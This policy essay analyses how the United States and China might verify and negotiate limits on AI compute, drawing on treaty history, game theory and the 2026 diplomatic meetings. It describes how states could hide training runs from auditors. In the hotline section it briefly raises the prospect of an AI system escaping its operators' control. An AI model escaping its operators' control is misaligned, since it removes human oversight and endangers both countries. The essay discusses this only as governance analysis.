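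Accounting for computing power combines several of these methods. A developer declares what its chips have been doing, and inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. They can rerun parts of a declared training run on trusted computers and compare the site's power use with what the declared work should have needed. This could expose a large secret training run at a known site. But a cheat might disguise forbidden work as permitted work, or exaggerate how much computing a permitted job needed and use the spare capacity for forbidden work.

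Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every hour of chip time with its purpose and publish the totals. In their example, the share of chip time spent on making models more capable is 66 percent without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. They argue that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

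That is accurate enough to confirm a general slowdown, but it could still miss a lot of computing. At a company with a million chips, an error of 6 percent of all computing would amount to 60,000 chips, which could do 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks at the rate assumed earlier.

Companies could probably start logging how their chips are used within months, as they already need to know this. A system that rival states would trust would probably take a few years, because it needs tamper-proof equipment and trusted computers that nobody has yet tested at scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the recordings what the cluster had done.

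### Guarantees built into chips

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is an extra processor housed with an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It can certify what the chip has done, or stop the chip from breaking an agreed rule, without showing the owner's code to inspectors. It is therefore the most direct attempt to avoid the trade-off between transparency and security.

The main weakness of hardware-enabled guarantees is that each government would suspect the other of building in a secret flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One answer is to put a guarantee processor from each bloc in the chip, which would lock itself if the two disagreed. This might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price, and it works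 best with only two blocs.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one doctored device if someone had doctored 1,000 of them, and a 95 percent chance if someone had doctored 3,000. A large secret training run would need thousands of doctored chips, but a thief might need only one to extract a powerful model.

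The guarantees also depend on cryptography, because a chip signs its records to prove they are genuine. A country that could forge the signatures could fake the records. The companies have not said which algorithms the December discoveries affect, so designers would be wise to use the newer post-quantum standards.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and places those that a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips and remote off-switches, at the research stage. Some chips already have simpler security features, which companies use to protect their data. A trusted design would probably take several years to develop, and older chips would remain in use after that. If the world's computing power doubled every year, older chips would still provide an eighth of it three years after the new design was introduced.

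### Inspections

Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, install cameras and check that the equipment matches what the owner declared. Some proposals would also let them visit a suspicious site at short notice. Forbidden software would be harder to detect, because the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work, and a developer could copy a model to another site before inspectors arrived.

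Both countries have long experience with nuclear and chemical inspections, so visits could probably begin within months of an agreement. Negotiating access would take longer than training the inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the owner can shut a site down if other checks leave doubt, and inspectors can confirm that it is off without learning how its models work. But a government would lose whatever the site earned, so this is a last resort.

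Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a milder model, a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. American companies are unlikely to offer Chinese officials that access, but Beijing could still learn something from what the evaluators published if it believed they were independent.

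Regular visits could also calm a crisis, because inspectors already in place could quickly disprove a rumour that a rival was close to superintelligence. But any government that expelled them during a crisis, perhaps only to protect its military secrets, would seem to confirm the rumour.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work on a forbidden project can reveal things that satellites and power meters can't, such as its purpose. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to ready, because they are fairly simple and have precedents. Either could start within months. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies between people's accounts. Better lie detection might help them, though a government could easily abuse it.

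The chance that an insider exposes a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A project that relied on AI agents would need fewer people, so automated research could make exposure by an insider less likely just as it made cheating more valuable.

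Employees in either country who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk prison, and the Chinese government has more power than the US government to watch and silence such employees. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own states, but that protection would be hard to provide inside the country that was cheating.

### Finding hidden sites

Logs, guarantees and routine inspections don't help with an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including a long list of measures by Scher and Thiergart and a 2025 study by Harack and colleagues. They found that the proposals focus more on controlling known sites than on finding unknown ones.

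New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Besides TSMC, supply depends on three firms that make the specialized memory and on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site, provided China opened its own chip factories to the same checks.

Existing chips are harder to track because hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Whistleblowers and spies might find some, but smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records. If training efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,700 in two years. Those chips would draw less than two megawatts, far below what satellites can reliably detect.

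Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail. A register of new chips would reduce the problem, and the two governments could start one before agreeing on any limit. The longer they wait, the more unregistered chips inspectors would later have to find.

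## Whether two parties make restraint easier

In a duopoly, a chip register or a limit on AI would need the consent of only two governments. Scholars disagree about how much that helps. A deal between two parties is simpler to run, but anything one side gains from it is a gain for the other's main rival.

### The case for small numbers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better than large ones at producing things that benefit all their members. If two equal states share the benefit of a safer race, each gets half of what its own restraint produces. With five equal states, each gets only a fifth, so each has more reason to leave the restraint to others.

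Kenneth Oye applied the argument to relations between states in 1985. As the number of states grows, they have more interests to reconcile, and one of them is more likely to cheat or be unable to keep its word. Two states have one relationship to monitor, while five have ten. If each state had an independent 5 percent chance of cheating in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10 percent with two states and 23 percent with five.

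Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane explained why simple reciprocity, or answering like with like, works best between two parties. A state must be able to identify the cheat, punish it without hurting anyone else, and find the punishment worth the trouble. When there are only two states, one that has kept its word and discovers a breach knows the other is responsible. If one of five states builds a forbidden data centre and another responds by building its own, the response also harms the other three. Those three may also each wait for another state to act.

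With AI, it may be less obvious who broke a limit, even between two states, because a company could do so without telling its government, perhaps at a site in a third country.

### When the rival's gain counts as a loss

In 1988 Joseph Grieco objected that this reasoning assumes states care only about their own gains, when they also care about relative gains, because a partner that gets more out of a deal may use the difference against them later. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that this worry depends heavily on the number of states involved. Every relative gain counts in full when a state has a single rival, but a state with several partners may do slightly worse than one of them and still do better than the rest.

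Suppose two states decide each year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is the better choice in any single year, but repetition can change that. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A state that races first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. If each state values next year's payoff at *d* times this year's, both keep holding back when *d* is at least 0.5.

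Now let each state subtract *r* times its rival's payoff from its own. Breaking the deal gains 1 + 2*r* this year, because the cheat also enjoys the rival's loss of 2. The punishment costs only 1 − *r* a year, because the rival suffers too. Restraint then requires

*d* ≥ (1 + 2*r*)/(2 + *r*).

Suppose each of several states deals with the others in pairs and compares its payoff with their average payoff. With four partners, each partner's payoff gets a weight of only *r*/4.

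| Weight on rivals' payoffs (*r*) | Lowest *d* for two states | For three states | For five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 1 | impossible | 0.80 | 0.67 |

If a state dislikes its rival's gains half as much as it values its own, it must give much more weight to the future to cooperate with one partner than with four. Most of this difference comes from going from two states to three.

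The figures also show how quickly the parties would have to discover cheating. In the earlier examples, next year was worth 0.9 of this year. If cheating stayed hidden for two years, the relevant figure would be 0.9², or 0.81, and two states with *r* at 0.5 would barely keep their deal. If it stayed hidden for three years, the figure would be 0.73 and the deal would fail. Five states could tolerate a delay of about five years.

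Fear of a decisive lead makes restraint harder. If each government thinks there is a one-in-five chance every year that the race will end for good, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). That is enough to sustain restraint among five states but not between two, which need 0.80. Detecting cheating within six months would sustain the two-party deal, because *d* over half a year is 0.85. Fear of an AI disaster makes restraint easier. If the danger lowered the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1.5, two states would need a *d* of only 0.73.

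Nobody can measure *r* for Washington or Beijing, and it probably changes. An American leader who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything will put it close to 1. A Chinese leader confident that China's nuclear forces would survive an attack can reasonably choose a lower value, since an American gain would then be less dangerous. The two theories are therefore compatible. Two parties can police a deal more easily than five, but they also need to police it more effectively.

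### What the treaties show

| Agreement | Parties | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Japan gave notice in 1934, and it expired in 1936 |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I), 1972 | Two | Launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it into the 1980s |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two | Missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
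| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Two | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of a breach |

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about twice as long as the naval treaty, which gives some support to the small-numbers argument. The INF Treaty was also the most far-reaching of the three. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, with inspectors from each side watching the other.

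But the five naval powers reached agreement in under three months, while the 1972 agreements took two and a half years. The 1922 treaty was unusually easy to negotiate because battleships were easy to count and every other navy knew that the United States could outbuild it. The treaty's weakness was that it did not cap the number of cruisers, so the navies built more of them, much as the superpowers later put more warheads on a limited number of missiles.

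Both agreements led to disputes over relative strength. The naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five American tons. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan left after failing to win parity. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers to America's 1,054. American bombers and multiple warheads made up for the difference, but Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand equal numbers in future treaties.

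The United States has about five times China's computing power, so an AI treaty that froze current levels would leave China with a worse ratio than Japan's. For the two to be equal, the United States would have to give up about four-fifths of its computing power or let China build up to the American level.

American officials also cited a country outside the INF Treaty as a reason to leave it. China never joined and built large numbers of the missiles the treaty banned.

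### Companies and open models outside the bargain

By Segal's figures, the United States and China together had about 90 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025. Other countries had the remaining 10 percent, which is two-thirds of China's share, and China has stayed within months of the frontier. They could not easily do the same because their computing power is spread over many countries, but a freeze by the two leaders would give them a fixed level to reach.

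Others could start from open-weight models, and they would need fewer chips every year as training became more efficient. A two-party freeze might therefore hold for a few years, but to make it last longer, the two governments would have to control the supply of chips to everyone else.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe judge a bilateral deal insufficient for similar reasons. They count the European Union among the powers with significant AI capabilities and think private companies may matter as much as states. A true duopoly would weaken their objection about other states but not the one about companies.

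Each government would have to bind its own developers. In the United States, those companies can lobby, sue, or appeal to the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. The Chinese government can give orders more easily, but it has dozens of developers to monitor.

Open-weight models raise a further difficulty, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A ban on publishing the strongest models would hurt Chinese companies most, which publish most of them, while a cap on computing power would hurt American companies most. That difference might help negotiators, because each side could give up something the other fears and neither would have to bear the whole loss.

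### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva the following May, where the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Two months later China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

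The clearest result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so neither had much to gain by cheating, and the statement constrained them very little.

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After the visit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. But the announcement did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) writes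 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other.

China described the same meeting more loosely. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) that Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse. He also wanted them to combine their strengths instead of "guarding against each other". The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua was still calling it artificial intelligence two months later.

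The accounts of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military agreement. In that account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, without referring to weapons or armed forces.

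Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and later as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second, narrower version, an officer could approve a campaign and leave AI to choose thousands of targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

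The leaders also disagreed about regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The American rule on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement, but he also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

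Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In the Chinese account, this phrase covers trade, drug smuggling, online fraud and Taiwan as well as AI, so it means much more than neither side having reason to strike first or build up arms. An American official who takes "strategic stability" to be about missiles could misjudge what China believes it has agreed to.

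Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met on 19 November, and Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) lists nuclear arms among the subjects. By Snidal's reasoning, a third party should make relative gains matter less, but only if the three are separate rivals. If Washington expects China and Russia to act together, it will count both countries' gains against its own, as in a two-party bargain.

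### Confidence-building and arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control because they don't slow either country's AI development, change the balance between the two, or include any means of verification or enforcement.

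The model for such measures is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea set rules for warships that met at close quarters. Neither measure limited weapons. The 1972 agreement is a useful precedent for AI because it spelled out what captains should and should not do, which the September announcement did not.

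A communication channel can calm a crisis only if its messages carry information. Suppose an alarm leads officials to estimate a 50 percent chance of attack, and they ask the rival to explain. Suppose also that an innocent rival would send convincing evidence 80 percent of the time, and a rival preparing to attack could fake it 20 percent of the time. Receiving the evidence would then lower the estimate to 20 percent, below the 25 percent at which the more nervous state in the earlier crisis example would strike. If the rival can only send a denial, and would send one either way, the estimate stays at 50 percent.

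A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that calls on the existing hotlines to China had rung for hours in empty rooms. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A state can also lose an advantage by sharing news of an incident. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may affect networks in both countries. An early warning to Beijing would have helped protect those networks, but it might also have given up an intelligence advantage. The channel will be easiest to use for dangers that threaten both countries and give neither an advantage, such as an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

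Lonergan sees some basis for such cooperation. A 2021 Chinese paper on military AI listed miscalculation and conflict escalation among the dangers. But she notes that Beijing also regards AI as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, so the two governments may mean different things by safety.

### Why each side doubts the other

Chinese leaders have several reasons to distrust a deal with a stronger party. Chinese officials have long suspected that rules for safer encounters would mainly help American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast. The United States left both the ABM and INF treaties when it decided they no longer suited it. It could leave an AI treaty too, and if its lead had grown by then, China would be in a weaker position. This is Powell's commitment problem, and talks do little to ease it while Washington is tightening its chip rules.

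American sceptics think China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. They add that China is behind in models and chips and so would gain by slowing everyone else down. They compare the likely result to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record in nuclear arms control.

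The concern about unequal enforcement is serious, because an American company that broke a treaty would risk lawsuits and leaks that a Chinese company might not. The historical comparisons with Soviet and German cheating are weaker. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the ABM Treaty, but the breach did not give Moscow a working national missile defense. Germany got away with rearming partly because Britain and France could not agree on a response, as the small-numbers argument predicts for a treaty with many enforcers.

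Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips, software and talent instead of negotiating. They argue that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, because restricted chips reach China through false paperwork in Singapore and Chinese organisations rent them through cloud services. But their own policy would have to stop both practices without any Chinese help.

Whether a treaty would favour China or the United States depends on what it limits. If the two countries capped models at the level of today's best American one, China would reach the cap within months and the American lead would disappear, as Dodge and Hochberg fear. If they froze computing power instead, the United States would keep its fivefold advantage while the freeze lasted, as Chinese officials fear. A workable treaty would probably have to combine both kinds of limit, so that neither government could see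 it as a plan to hold its country back.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI without limiting AI itself. Members would run military systems on separate networks and hardware, and might also have to put verifiable digital markers in them. The systems would have to explain their decisions in a form that people could check, and regular audits would confirm that they had the required features.

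A US–China cartel would apply stricter rules to outsiders and make compliance a condition of receiving military AI or security guarantees. The precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on common terms for selling civilian nuclear technology and kept India from buying sensitive items until 2008. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Washington and Moscow cooperated in the 1960s, made it harder for Iran to hide its nuclear work because Iran had already accepted inspections.

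Relative gains are less of an obstacle to a bargain like this. When two leading states agree to hold back everyone else, neither has to fall behind the other, and both gain on the rest. Rivals that cannot agree to limit themselves may therefore still agree to limit third parties, as the superpowers did in the 1960s during their arms race.

Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Some would want the higher prices that certified goods can bring, as timber companies do when they meet the Forest Stewardship Council's standards. Others would fear exclusion. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Governments can also pay some of the costs, as they do by policing the trade in conflict diamonds at their borders. The argument is convincing for companies that sell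 to armed forces, but a developer that earns its money from consumers would lose little by staying out.

The proposal also depends on conditions that may not last. Vaynman and Volpe say that any secret advantage a member gains by cheating must be small and short-lived, and that the first state to build general intelligence must not be able to eliminate its rivals. They assume the leading powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. The faster progress reported in late 2026 makes that assumption less safe than it was when they wrote in 2025.

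A cartel also needs something to withhold. The nuclear suppliers could refuse to sell reactors and enrichment equipment, but an AI cartel cannot withhold open-weight models that anyone can download. It could withhold chips, although the essential factories are in Taiwan and the essential machines are made in the Netherlands. Washington and Beijing would need the Dutch government and the authorities in Taipei to cooperate, and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state it could sign an agreement with.
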